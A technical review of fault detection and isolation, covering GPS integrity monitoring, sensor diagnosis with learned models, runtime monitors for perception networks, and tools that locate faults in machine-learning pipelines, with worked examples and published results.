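Aircraft GPS receivers use residuals to check the satellites, which is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for pilots, *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, a receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position, five to detect a corrupted signal, and six to exclude the faulty satellite and keep navigating.

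The receiver needs four satellite signals to work out its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A fifth signal gives one spare equation, so the receiver can detect that the five are inconsistent, but it can't identify the bad one because any four signals will fit some position exactly. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and test the remaining five. If only one satellite is faulty, and the error is large enough, the only consistent group is the one without it.

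A barometric altimeter can take the place of one satellite in both cases. The FAA warns pilots not to set it from the GPS altitude, whose large errors would invalidate the check. Setting it that way would also make the altimeter depend on the satellites it is supposed to help test.

GPS ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad satellite. But for certain landing approaches, the *ARAIM milestone 2 report* by ARAIM TSG, a group of US and European agencies and institutes, requires the advanced version of RAIM to warn of hazardously misleading information within six seconds. This version uses several countries' satellites, and 25 to 35 may be in view at once. More satellites make the monitoring stronger, but *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* notes that they also make it more likely that one is faulty.

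RAIM has separate messages for "too few satellites to check" and "the signals are inconsistent", so a pilot can tell a check that could not run from one that passed. RAIM is less effective when one cause corrupts many signals. The FAA calls it "only partially effective" against disruption that acts like spoofing, in which false signals imitate real ones. False signals can all be consistent with the same wrong position, which keeps the residuals small.

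### When the model uses the suspect reading

Now suppose a neural network replaces the car's motion model. Its developers trained it on recorded drives and included the wheel reading among its inputs because that reading normally tracks the speed closely. The car is travelling at 20 m/s when the wheel sensor fails and reads 14.0. The radar correctly reads 20.1. The network relies mostly on the wheel reading and outputs 14.2.

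The residuals are −6.1, −0.2 and 5.9, which again gives the pattern (1,0,1). In the signature table, this pattern corresponds to a radar fault, but the radar is the only source that is right.

The table is correct only if a wheel fault doesn't change the model's output. With this network, a wheel fault has the same signature as a radar fault, so the residuals narrow the fault to the wheel or the radar but can't distinguish between them. The signs of the residuals don't help either, because a faulty radar can read too high or too low. If the network had based only half its estimate on the wheel reading, it would have output about 17, and the pattern would have been (1,1,1), as if two sources had failed.

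The network's prediction agreed with the wheel sensor because it had copied the wheel reading, so the agreement was no evidence that the reading was correct. Physical models can have the same weakness, as the observer's fading residual shows. However, an engineer chose the observer's gain and can calculate its effect. A network's dependence on the wheel reading comes from training, so engineers have to measure it by altering that input in recorded data. They can then correct the signature table. They could also remove the wheel reading from the network's inputs, which restores the original signatures but probably makes the predictions less accurate.

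Researchers have tried to design residuals that respond only to particular faults. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) combines neural networks with structural analysis, which uses only which variables appear in which physical equations. Engineers can then work out which faults a residual should respond to before they know any parameter values. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) trains one recurrent network per sensor. The developers add artificial faults to that sensor's recorded readings and train its network to output the fault, while limiting the influence of faults in the other sensors. The method needs no recordings of real faults.

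### Results with learned models

The most detailed recent test is in Dahiya and Gupta's *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026). They took measurements from a real 12-litre engine at 217 steady operating points and added synthetic faults to five sensors, one at a time. Their models predict each sensor's reading from engine speed, torque and the other four sensors' readings, so a bad pressure reading distorts the predictions for air flow, exhaust recirculation and nitrogen oxides even when those three sensors are working correctly.

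To find the faulty sensor, the method estimates what a suspect sensor should have read, using speed, torque and one other sensor. It then puts this estimate into a separate model that predicts a third sensor's reading, to see whether the prediction improves. The separate model doesn't use the sensor that helped produce the estimate, so the check doesn't just compare that sensor with itself. Each suspect's score is the sum of these improvements over a group of 20 operating points, and the method identifies the suspect with the highest score as faulty.

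On engine speeds left out of training, the system raised an alarm for 80.0% of the groups with a fault, and 96.7% of those alarms led to the right sensor. It also tried to name the type of fault and could withhold a doubtful diagnosis. It issued one for 77.3% of the groups, and 92.1% of these had both the sensor and the type right. The 31,500 groups reuse the same 217 points, so they are far from independent tests. Results also varied widely by type:

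| Fault | Groups that raised an alarm | Issued diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 100% | 99.98% |
| Constant offset | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Intermittent zeros | 80.1% | 96.0% |
| Wrong scale | 57.1% | 63.1% |
| Readings capped at a limit | 25.7% | 65.2% |

Blaming the sensor with the largest scaled prediction error worked about as well, identifying the right sensor in 97.4% of alarms. Shared inputs evidently did less damage here than in the car example, perhaps because each prediction used six inputs and no single one dominated.

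Accuracy on healthy data does not measure how a model behaves when one of its inputs is wrong. In a preliminary comparison, the best predictor of healthy readings, an ensemble of randomized decision trees, explained 99.2% of their variation but identified the faulty sensor in only 78.2% of cases. A polynomial regression explained 99.1% of the variation and identified the faulty sensor in 92.6% of cases.

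The system also diagnosed faults in 6.7% of healthy groups, and all of these errors occurred in two of the 21 test runs. In both runs, the system had to predict readings at the same three engine speeds, including the lowest in the data, without having trained on them. It diagnosed faults in 90 of 120 healthy groups in one run and 79 of 120 in the other. It mistook model errors for sensor faults, a problem that Lou and colleagues described in 1985.

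Small faults are also hard to detect. Dahiya and Gupta ran a simpler procedure on a public benchmark of simulated jet-engine data, and it detected 36.9% of the readings with an active fault. It detected every fault larger than five standard deviations of the healthy prediction error, but under 10% of those smaller than three. For faults below one standard deviation, the alarm rate was under 5%, no better than the 5.1% on healthy readings. When a faulty reading triggered an alarm, the procedure identified the right sensor 89.4% of the time.

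Residuals from a learned model can be nearly as useful for diagnosing faults as those from a physical model, at least in simulation. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) simulated 19 kinds of engine fault and compared residuals from a paired simulation with residuals from a recurrent network used in its place. The macro-F1 score, which balances missed faults against false ones and averages over the classes, was 96.1% for the simulation and 95.5% for the network. The network ran about four times as fast.

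Fault types absent from training are harder to identify. Dahiya and Gupta tried offsets that varied with engine load, sensors stuck at one value, and faults in two sensors at once. The system raised an alarm for every group, but then wrongly gave 98.5%, 90.2% and 98.2% of the faults, respectively, one of the five labels it already knew. Letting it withhold a diagnosis hardly helped. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026), a study of metal welding, traces this kind of error to the classifier's final layer, which has to choose a predefined class. Its method instead uses the network's hidden layers to detect unfamiliar faults.

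Finding the faulty sensor depends less on having seen that type of fault before, because different faults in the same sensor can produce the same residual pattern. A stuck radar and an offset radar, for example, both give (1,0,1) once the error is large enough. In a smaller experiment, Dahiya and Gupta added offsets to two engine sensors at once. The first sensor they identified was faulty in 98.7% of cases. They then replaced its reading with an estimate and repeated the search, and found both faulty sensors in 86.1% of cases.

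## Can a monitor tell a bad sensor from a bad perception model?

An engine's pressure sensor reports one number at a time, and a model can predict that number well enough to give a useful residual. A camera reports millions of pixel values, and no model predicts an ordinary street scene that closely. Engineers therefore monitor a camera and its detector by measuring image quality, scoring how far the input differs from the training data, or estimating the detector's uncertainty. A dirty lens can raise any of these alarms, but so can an unusual scene or a badly trained detector.

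### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) tests three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude and rejects images taken outside the normal approach. The second, an image monitor, measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. The third, an activity monitor, checks values inside the network just before its output and rejects a detection if they fall outside the ranges typical of correct detections.

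The test used 2,212 synthetic images, followed by corrupted copies of them. Corrupting an image doesn't change the aircraft's position, so only the image and activity monitors could respond to the corruption. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

| Images | Network wrong | Image monitor rejects, of wrong / correct images | Activity monitor rejects, of wrong / correct images |
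|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% / 99.7% | 12% / 17% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |

The image monitor detected noise almost perfectly, but noise in an image is not necessarily the cause of the network's error on it. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images without added noise and on 31.9% with mild noise. If the noise corrected no mistakes, about 63% of the errors on the noisy images would have happened without it, and it would be wrong to blame the camera for them.

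With moderate frosted blur, the image monitor did worse than rejecting images at random. This kind of blur evidently leaves the four measured properties close to normal.

The activity monitor has a different problem because, as Dario and colleagues point out, unusual activity can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one. They would reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for monitors that use only the input, which would exclude most of the methods published under that name. On the unaltered images, the three monitors together caught 48% of the network's errors and also rejected 39% of the images it had got right.

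A perception model's internal activity can still carry some information about the sensor. *Vmem-φ* (2026) describes a sensor-health score based on activity inside a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness rather than whole images. The score clearly distinguished several of six families of artificial corruption from normal operation, but for others the activity contained little useful evidence.

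### Uncertainty from the data or from the model

Some methods try to separate the two causes directly. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, for example from noise or an ambiguous scene. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data should reduce it. A common way to estimate both is to train several networks for the same task and split the entropy H of their average prediction:

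H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

Suppose two networks each give a 50% probability that an image contains a van. They agree, so all of the uncertainty, which is one bit, counts as aleatoric. If one network gives 100% and the other 0%, all of it counts as epistemic. But two networks with the same poor training might both give 50% for a van in a sharp image, and the formula would attribute the uncertainty to the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show more generally that bias in a model inflates the aleatoric estimate and lowers the epistemic one, so a weak model can be mistaken for a noisy input.

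Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimates often rise and fall together in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that they can be almost perfectly correlated, and that aleatoric estimates are about as good as epistemic ones at flagging out-of-distribution inputs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes similar coupling in networks that label each pixel of an image.

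Better training can reduce the overlap. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each kind of uncertainty its own part of the network, training one part on prediction errors and the other on ambiguous labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. The accuracy of such estimates is still hard to judge, partly because researchers have not agreed on definitions. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic datasets with known uncertainty, which researchers can use to check the estimates.

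Perfectly separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would not be enough to identify a dirty lens, because mud on the lens and a van half hidden behind a truck both make the data ambiguous. High epistemic uncertainty also would not show whether the scene was one that no developer could have expected or one that should have been covered in the training set.

### Combining tests in a diagnostic graph

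Since no single monitor is enough, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, its context, the flow of data, the model and the model's conclusions. In the main experiment on combining tests across a perception system, Antonante and colleagues (2022) represent the tests as a diagnostic graph with two sets of nodes. One set contains the failure modes, such as "the camera's list is missing an object". The other contains relations among them, each linked to the failure modes it involves. A relation can be a test result, such as a disagreement between camera and lidar, or prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module is faulty if its output is wrong.

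What a test result implies depends on how reliable the test is. For a test that compares two outputs, with one possible fault in each, the study defines three types:

| Faults present | Ideal test (OR) | Weak-OR | Weaker-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One | Fail | Fail | Pass or fail |
| Both | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

The Weak-OR type allows for two detectors that miss the same van and therefore agree.

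The deterministic method's search for the fewest faults takes this form:

minimize Σ fᵢ, with Σ fᵢ ≥ 1 over the modes covered by each failed test

Here fᵢ is 1 if failure mode i is active and 0 otherwise. Further conditions express the prior knowledge. The experiments assumed Weaker-OR tests, so a passed test adds no condition. If the camera–radar test fails and the lidar–radar test passes, an engineer would probably suspect the camera, but the method ignores the pass and treats the camera and radar as equally good explanations.

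A factor graph uses probabilities instead, so passed tests count as well. If a test detects an active fault i with probability dᵢ, and an inactive one triggers a false alarm with probability aᵢ, then

P(pass) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ) over active faults × ∏ (1 − aᵢ) over inactive faults

The program multiplies the probabilities of all the test results by the probabilities of the faults, and searches for the most probable combination of faults. For example, suppose the camera's list is wrong 20% of the time and the radar's 5%, with d = 0.9 and a = 0.02 for both. If the test that compares them fails, there is a 69% chance that only the camera's list is wrong, 15% that only the radar's is, 12% that the test gave a false alarm, and 4% that both lists are wrong.

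The formula gives a test a higher probability of failing when both lists are wrong than when only one is. This is a weakness, because two lists that are missing the same van will match, and the test will pass.

The learned alternative is a graph neural network. It passes numerical messages between neighbouring nodes and learns from labelled examples which failure modes to mark as active.

### The Apollo experiment

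Antonante and colleagues tested these methods in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and the fusion code that merges their lists of detected objects. Each list could have the wrong number of objects, an object more than 2.5 metres out of place, or an object of the wrong class. Comparing each of the six pairs of lists for these three problems gives 18 tests.

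The team ran the tests every 0.3 seconds in difficult scenarios, such as an overturned truck in the lane or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. This produced 1,650 samples, of which 1,320 were used for training and 165 for the final test. The table gives the percentage of failure modes whose state each method got right.

| Method | All | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3 | 96.7 | 83.0 |
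| Best graph neural network | 92.8 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Fewest faults | 91.1 | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| Reliability ranking | 92.4 | 94.6 | 85.6 |
| Blame everything in a failed test | 84.8 | 89.1 | 72.1 |

The reliability ranking was the best method for finding faulty modules, although it is a very simple rule. The designers ranked the radar as most reliable, followed by the fusion code, the lidar and the camera, and when two lists disagree, the rule marks the lower-ranked module as faulty. It can never find the radar at fault, so its success probably depends on how often the radar happened to be right in these scenarios. It also made only 17 more correct decisions than the factor graph, out of 660 (four modules in each of 165 samples). Samples taken 0.3 seconds apart are far from independent, so the order of the methods could easily change on other data.

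Accuracy also overstates how well the factor graph performs, because it counts correctly marking a healthy part as a success. The factor graph's recall was 67.1%, so it missed about a third of the active failure modes. Of the failure modes it reported, 85.2% were real.

The factor graph was right about whether any fault was present 76.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for raising an alarm whenever any test failed. The factor graph was less accurate at this because it sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm.

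According to k-diagnosability theory, these 18 tests are enough to identify up to five simultaneous faults if every test is ideal. The number falls to three with Weak-OR tests and to zero with Weaker-OR tests.

### A deer that two detectors missed

The researchers also tried the factor graph on a new scenario, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer, but the camera's detector missed it. Their object lists disagreed, and the monitor correctly reported that the camera's list was missing an object 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds.

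As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar's detector missed it too, so the camera and lidar lists matched. Comparisons with the radar could not reveal the error, because each test covers only the area that both sensors can see. For a few metres no test failed and the monitor reported no fault, although two detectors were wrong. The alarm returned when the radar detected the deer again.

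Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could keep a record of the deer after it leaves the radar's view, since it is unlikely to have vanished. That would help only if some sensor had detected the deer earlier.

In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor gave no false alarms and warned an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision.

### What counted as a faulty module

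To label the samples, the researchers compared each module's list with the simulator's record of the true objects and marked the module as faulty whenever its list was wrong. A detector that misses a van because the image is ruined therefore gets the same label as one that misses a van in a sharp image. The fault in the camera and lidar detectors appears in the graph as an "out-of-distribution sample", but the labels do not depend on whether the input was unusual. The graph also has no node for the lens or any other sensor hardware.

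The same rule applies to the fusion code. If all three detectors miss the deer and the fusion code merges their lists as its programmers intended, the merged list is still wrong, so the fusion module counts as faulty. The 83.0% for modules therefore measures how well the monitor finds modules with wrong outputs, not how well it finds where an error began.

Engineers could add a node for the camera hardware and connect it to an image test. The runway results suggest the test would need to be much better than a check of brightness and edges.

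Tracking dependencies between components can prevent some of the misplaced blame. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes diagnosis software for automated shuttles that includes a graph of which components rely on which. When the localization system was deliberately made to fail in an experiment, the software switched the perception checks that depend on it to an "ignore" state so that they did not add faults to the report.

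### Causing the faults on purpose

A fair test of whether a monitor can tell sensor faults from model faults requires runs with known faults of each kind. Recent tools mainly supply sensor faults. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 routines that corrupt recorded camera, lidar and radar data and label every frame with the affected part and the severity. They deliberately exclude errors made by the perception models. They have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, and advise checking any diagnosis method trained on synthetic faults against real degraded data.

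A failure that follows an injected fault may have another cause. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes FADE, a tool that injects camera and lidar faults into driving tests. Some safety violations happen even without an injected fault, so FADE uses differential testing, which compares runs with and without the fault. If the same crash happens in both runs, the sensor fault was not needed to cause it. The runway study allows a similar comparison because it has clean and corrupted copies of every image.

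*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the causes while a robot is operating. Its method predicts the results of a set of tests under each possible fault and compares them with the actual results. One test counts the landmarks that the robot's software finds in an image. A low count might mean that the camera is damaged, or just that it is facing a smooth surface. The expected count comes from the robot's estimated position and a map of known landmarks, and an actual count far below it makes damage more likely.

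The robot can also move to gather better evidence. The method favours movements after which the possible faults would produce clearly different test results, and penalises straying too far from the mission. In a demonstration with a space robot exploring an asteroid, the method correctly distinguished between sensor damage, rapidly changing scenes and poor viewing conditions.

Those three causes did not include a badly trained network. Han and colleagues intend the method to cover algorithmic errors as well, but engineers would first have to measure how the tests behave when the network is at fault. The method also assumes that only one fault is present, so it does not cover combinations such as a dirty lens in front of a weak detector.

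### When one network does everything

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a planned path. It doesn't have to produce a separate list of objects, so a monitor may have no intermediate output to compare. Some of these models also write a short explanation of what they are doing, and *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests whether changes in that explanation can serve as an alarm.

The monitor compared the model's explanations of the same scene with and without artificial corruption, and raised an alarm when they differed. With mild noise, it caught 78.7% of the unsafe cases and gave a false alarm in 4.1% of the others. It missed more unsafe cases when the corruption was severe.

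A car on the road has no clean copy of the scene to compare against, so *Lost in Fog* proposes comparing explanations from consecutive frames, or training a small classifier to predict from the explanation when the path will be wrong. Comparing frames would probably miss a lens that had been dirty since the start of the drive, because the dirt would cause no sudden change. Neither method would tell a bad image from a model that tolerates too little noise. Engineers could run an independent radar or lidar detector beside the model to restore some of the missing comparisons, but they would then have to maintain part of the modular system that the model was supposed to replace.

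## How is the faulty stage of a machine-learning pipeline found?

A detector may miss a van because of a mistake that someone made months before the drive. Engineers make a learned component in stages: they collect and label records, prepare them with ordinary code, and run a program that trains the model. In the car, preparation code runs again on every camera image before the image reaches the detector. If the detector finds fewer vans than it should, the fault can be in any of four places:

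- The data in use may have changed, for instance because the cars now drive in snow.
- The training data may contain errors, such as vans labelled as trucks.
- The training program may have a mistake, such as an unsuitable loss function (the formula for the error that training tries to reduce).
- The preparation code may have a mistake, such as swapping the red and blue channels of the image.

### Checking the data first

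Data validation is the simplest way to look for changed inputs. Engineers record what the training data look like, including image size, the range of each value and the share of missing values. A program then compares each new batch with this record.

Running the checks before and after the preparation code helps locate the fault. Suppose the code should divide pixel values by 255, and an update removes the division. The raw images pass, but the prepared images contain values up to 255 where the record allows at most 1, so the preparation code is at fault. If the raw images had failed too, the camera or the scene would be a more likely explanation.

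*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) tested several debugging tools on 100 faulty training scripts. One tool, UMLAUT, checks for missing values, values outside typical limits and images of the wrong shape. It found 8 of the 19 data-related faults and raised 27 false alarms.

Validation can't catch a van labelled as a truck, because both labels are allowed. As in the runway tests, a failed check also doesn't prove that the change did any harm.

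### How much did each change matter?

When a model's error rate rises, engineers can calculate how much of the rise comes from each change in the data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the usual two-part split:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

ℓ is the loss, which can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Z₀ and Z₁ are the average losses on a given kind of input before and after the change, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new mix of inputs. The part in brackets is the covariate shift, the effect of a different mix of inputs. The last part is the outcome shift, the effect of a changed relation between the inputs and the correct answers.

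Suppose the detector's results look like this:

| | Share of images, before | Share of images, after | Vans missed, before | Vans missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Night | 10% | 40% | 10% | 15% |

The overall miss rate has risen 4.4 points, from 2.8% to 7.2%. With the new mix and the old miss rates, it would have been 5.2%, so covariate shift accounts for 2.4 points and outcome shift for the other 2.0.

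The split depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the miss rates first and the mix second gives 0.5 points to outcome shift and 3.9 to covariate shift. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) avoids an arbitrary choice of order by averaging each shift's share over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value. In this example, outcome shift gets 1.25 points and covariate shift 3.15. The method can also divide a drop among many shifts, such as changes in patients' ages and in their vital signs.

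Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing some of the older patients, and applied it to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in age. Adding older patients to the training data and retraining reduced the increase by 36.6%, which worked better than retraining with the 250 Southern records available. This confirms that age mattered, although its true share of the increase is unknown.

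The method needs a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues show why with a simple model that predicts Y from X. The model's performance can change by exactly the same amount whether X causes Y and X shifts, or Y causes X and Y shifts, but the source of the change is different. In general, data alone can't establish which variable causes the other.

The method also estimates the effect of each shift by reweighting old examples, so it can't estimate the effect of snow if none of those examples contain snow. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) adds a separate term for examples that were rare or absent in training.

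Average performance can hide a large drop in a small group. Singh and colleagues therefore test whether performance has become much worse in any sufficiently large subgroup, and then which variables could explain the drop. Their method doesn't need a causal graph. It keeps every explanation that cannot be rejected from the data, so many explanations may remain when the dataset is small.

None of these calculations directly identifies a faulty stage. In the example, the detector may miss more vans at night because of rain, a dirty lens or preparation code that darkens the images. If nobody recorded these conditions, they would all count as outcome shift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk* (2026) tests for changes in the mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes the rest of the deterioration to "intrinsic model degradation".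 In a pipeline, the rest could equally come from code that runs before the model.

### Tracing an error to its source records

An error in the training data can come from a source record or from a preparation step that altered it. To tell these apart, engineers need to know which source records and steps produced each training example. Some software records this automatically. SciPipe, a tool for scientific workflows, writes an audit file for every completed step that lists its inputs, outputs and parent tasks, as Paleyes and Lawrence (2023) explain in *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems*.

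Suppose the detector often mistakes vans for trucks. Engineers can trace the error as follows:

1. They leave out one group of training examples at a time, retrain the detector, and see which omission makes the mistakes rarer.
2. They look up where the harmful examples came from. Most might come from one supplier and have passed through the code that converts its labels.
3. They compare the examples before and after that code. If a label was "van" before and "truck" after, the conversion code is wrong. If it was already "truck", the supplier made the mistake.
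4. They correct the labels, retrain, and check that the detector improves.

Retraining results vary from run to run, so engineers may have to retrain several times to see the effect of a small group of examples. Steps that merge or average records make tracing harder because each example then has many sources. Missing examples are even harder to trace. If a filter wrongly discards every example of a stalled van, no remaining training example leads back to the mistake, so engineers also need a log of what each step removed.

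### Faults in the training program

Most tools for debugging training programs examine only the model and its training. Morovati and colleagues built FL4Deep to cover the whole pipeline, including data handling and deployment. It extracts facts from the script and its environment, such as the layers, loss function and library versions, and collects measurements after each round of training. Three small classifiers vote on which faults these measurements suggest. FL4Deep combines this information in a graph of facts, applies rules that link known problems to parts of the pipeline, and ranks the suspected faults by how common they were in earlier studies.

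For each type of fault, the table compares FL4Deep with the best of four earlier tools. The optimizer adjusts the model during training, and activation functions transform the values passed between layers.

| Fault | Cases | Found by FL4Deep | Found by best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 19 | 16 | 8 (UMLAUT) |
| Different libraries in training and use | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Loss function | 16 | 11 | 10 (DeepLocalize) |
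| Too few rounds of training | 15 | 8 | 9 (DeepFD) |
| Optimizer | 10 | 3 | 5 (DeepFD) |
| Activation function | 26 | 24 | 26 (UMLAUT) |

FL4Deep found 82 of the 106 faults and raised 13 false alarms. UMLAUT found every activation-function fault only because it reported one in each of the 100 scripts.

FL4Deep works mainly as a checklist. Without the facts from the script and its surroundings it found only 27 faults, but without the training measurements it still found 69. It found all the library mismatches because it has a rule that compares library versions. Its "data" faults are mistakes in how the code handles data, such as a missing preparation step, so the results don't show whether it can find wrong labels. The 100 scripts came from only 20 forum posts, whose code the researchers altered to create more faults, and all used Keras or TensorFlow.

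Later work found that tools of this kind often fail on other programs. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tested four earlier tools and the language model GPT-4 on 22 faults. The best of the four tools found an average of 31% of the faulty settings in each program, and GPT-4 found 84%. GPT-4 also listed many settings that were not among the known faults, so its average precision was 0.39.

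Kim and colleagues then searched for other changes that repaired each program at least as well as the known fix, and found some for 18 of the 22 faults. Counting these as correct answers too raised the best tool's score to 61% and GPT-4's to 91%. So a bad training run may have no single faulty setting, because changing either the learning rate or the activation function might repair it.

Tools that learn to recognize faults from measurements taken during training can also perform poorly on programs they were not trained on. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, planted faults in 38 real programs and recorded 5,542 training runs. A classifier had to choose among four types of fault, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.25. It scored 0.469 when its training data included other runs of the same programs, but only 0.279 on new programs.

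The classifier had largely learned to recognize the programs. In a version with six fault types, Jahan shuffled the fault labels among each program's runs, and accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.41.

Detecting that something is wrong works much better on new programs. A classifier using measurements from the first round of training scored 0.918 at distinguishing runs whose loss exploded from other runs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding measurements of the loss's curvature raised the score to 0.977.

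Localization is easier when engineers have a correct version for comparison. *TTrace* (2025) describes a system that checks training run on many processors by comparing its intermediate results with those of a trusted single-processor version, allowing for rounding errors. The system detected 14 bugs in the widely used Megatron-LM software, three of them new. If no trusted version exists, engineers can use TrainCheck, which infers rules that training should obey and uses them to detect silent errors, according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026).

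### Following a change through a dataflow program

Some programs consist of separate steps connected by streams of data. The software that runs them, called a dataflow engine, has a complete map of the connections. Paleyes and Lawrence use this map as the causal graph, so they don't have to guess which steps influence each other inside the program.

Their method starts when a monitor detects a change in the final output. The method then works backward from the output, using data recorded on every stream before and after the change. At each step it tests whether the relation between inputs and outputs has changed, and gives each input stream a Shapley score for its contribution to the final change.

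In one demonstration, Paleyes and Lawrence used a program that processes car insurance claims and calculates payouts. They planted a bug in the step that sorts low-value claims into simple and complex ones, so that it marked them all as simple. The stream of simple claims received the highest score, equivalent to a probability of 50%. Only the sorting step feeds that stream, so a developer would know to check that step. The stream of complex claims came next, with 25%.

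The method also gave the highest average score to the right place in four other demonstrations:

- an increase of 50% in the amounts that customers claimed
- a delay in one step of an earthquake dashboard
- a change in either of the two inputs to a DNA analysis (two separate tests)

Paleyes and Lawrence ran each demonstration 20 times, but do not consider the method ready for production. None of the programs had more than 20 nodes, and the method doesn't allow loops. They have not studied streams that carry whole datasets, which many training pipelines use. Because the method compares data from before and after a change, it would miss a bug that was there from the start.

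### Counting deviations with SETA

An engineer who has no before-and-after comparison can create one by altering the input. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) does this for systems made of several neural networks. It adds fog, noise or blur to an image and checks whether each component's output keeps an expected relation to its output on the original image. Nobody has to label the correct answers.

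For an object detector, they require that:

- it finds no objects in the altered image that it did not find in the original
- each box that remains overlaps the original box by more than 0.9 (their shared area divided by their combined area)
- the remaining objects keep their classes
- it doesn't send objects to any additional classifiers

A classifier only has to give the same label. Let Zᵢ be 1 if component i breaks any of its relations and 0 otherwise. SETA counts a run as a system failure, written S = 0, if at least one component breaks a relation. The failure contribution of component i is

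FCᵢ = Σ Zᵢ · 1[S = 0] / Σ 1[S = 0]

where 1[S = 0] equals 1 in a failed run and 0 otherwise, and the sums cover every image and alteration. Dividing by the total for all components gives its share of the blame:

αᵢ = FCᵢ / Σⱼ FCⱼ

αᵢ is a component's share of all deviations, although the formula appears to measure how closely that component's deviations are associated with system failures. Any deviation counts as a system failure by definition, even if the final output is still right, so the condition S = 0 makes no difference to the numerator.

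Chowdhury and D'Souza applied SETA to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds signs and signals and passes some of them to five classifiers. Only two of the classifiers ran during the test. These are the published scores for three of the ten alterations:

| Component | Fog | Brightness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
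| Main-signal classifier | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The detector had the highest score for all ten alterations. The scores for each alteration should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.85, 1.05 and 0.38, so they can't be the shares the formula defines. The test also had no known faults to check the ranking against.

As a separate check, Chowdhury and D'Souza used SETA to predict the accuracy of three classifiers on altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

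| Classifier | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
| Custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

All three predictions were within two points of the actual accuracy, but SETA identified the custom network as the worst, although VGG16 was slightly worse. The test shows that counting changed labels can estimate accuracy well. It doesn't show whether SETA can locate a fault in a pipeline, because the three classifiers run in parallel and don't pass errors to one another.

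In the railway system, errors can pass from the detector to the classifiers. Suppose fog moves the detector's box in 300 of 1,000 images of speed signs, and in 240 of those the classifier changes its output label because the sign is badly cropped. The classifier also changes its label in 10 of the other 700 images. It then has 250 of the 550 deviations and gets 45% of the blame, although nearly all of its deviations may come from the detector.

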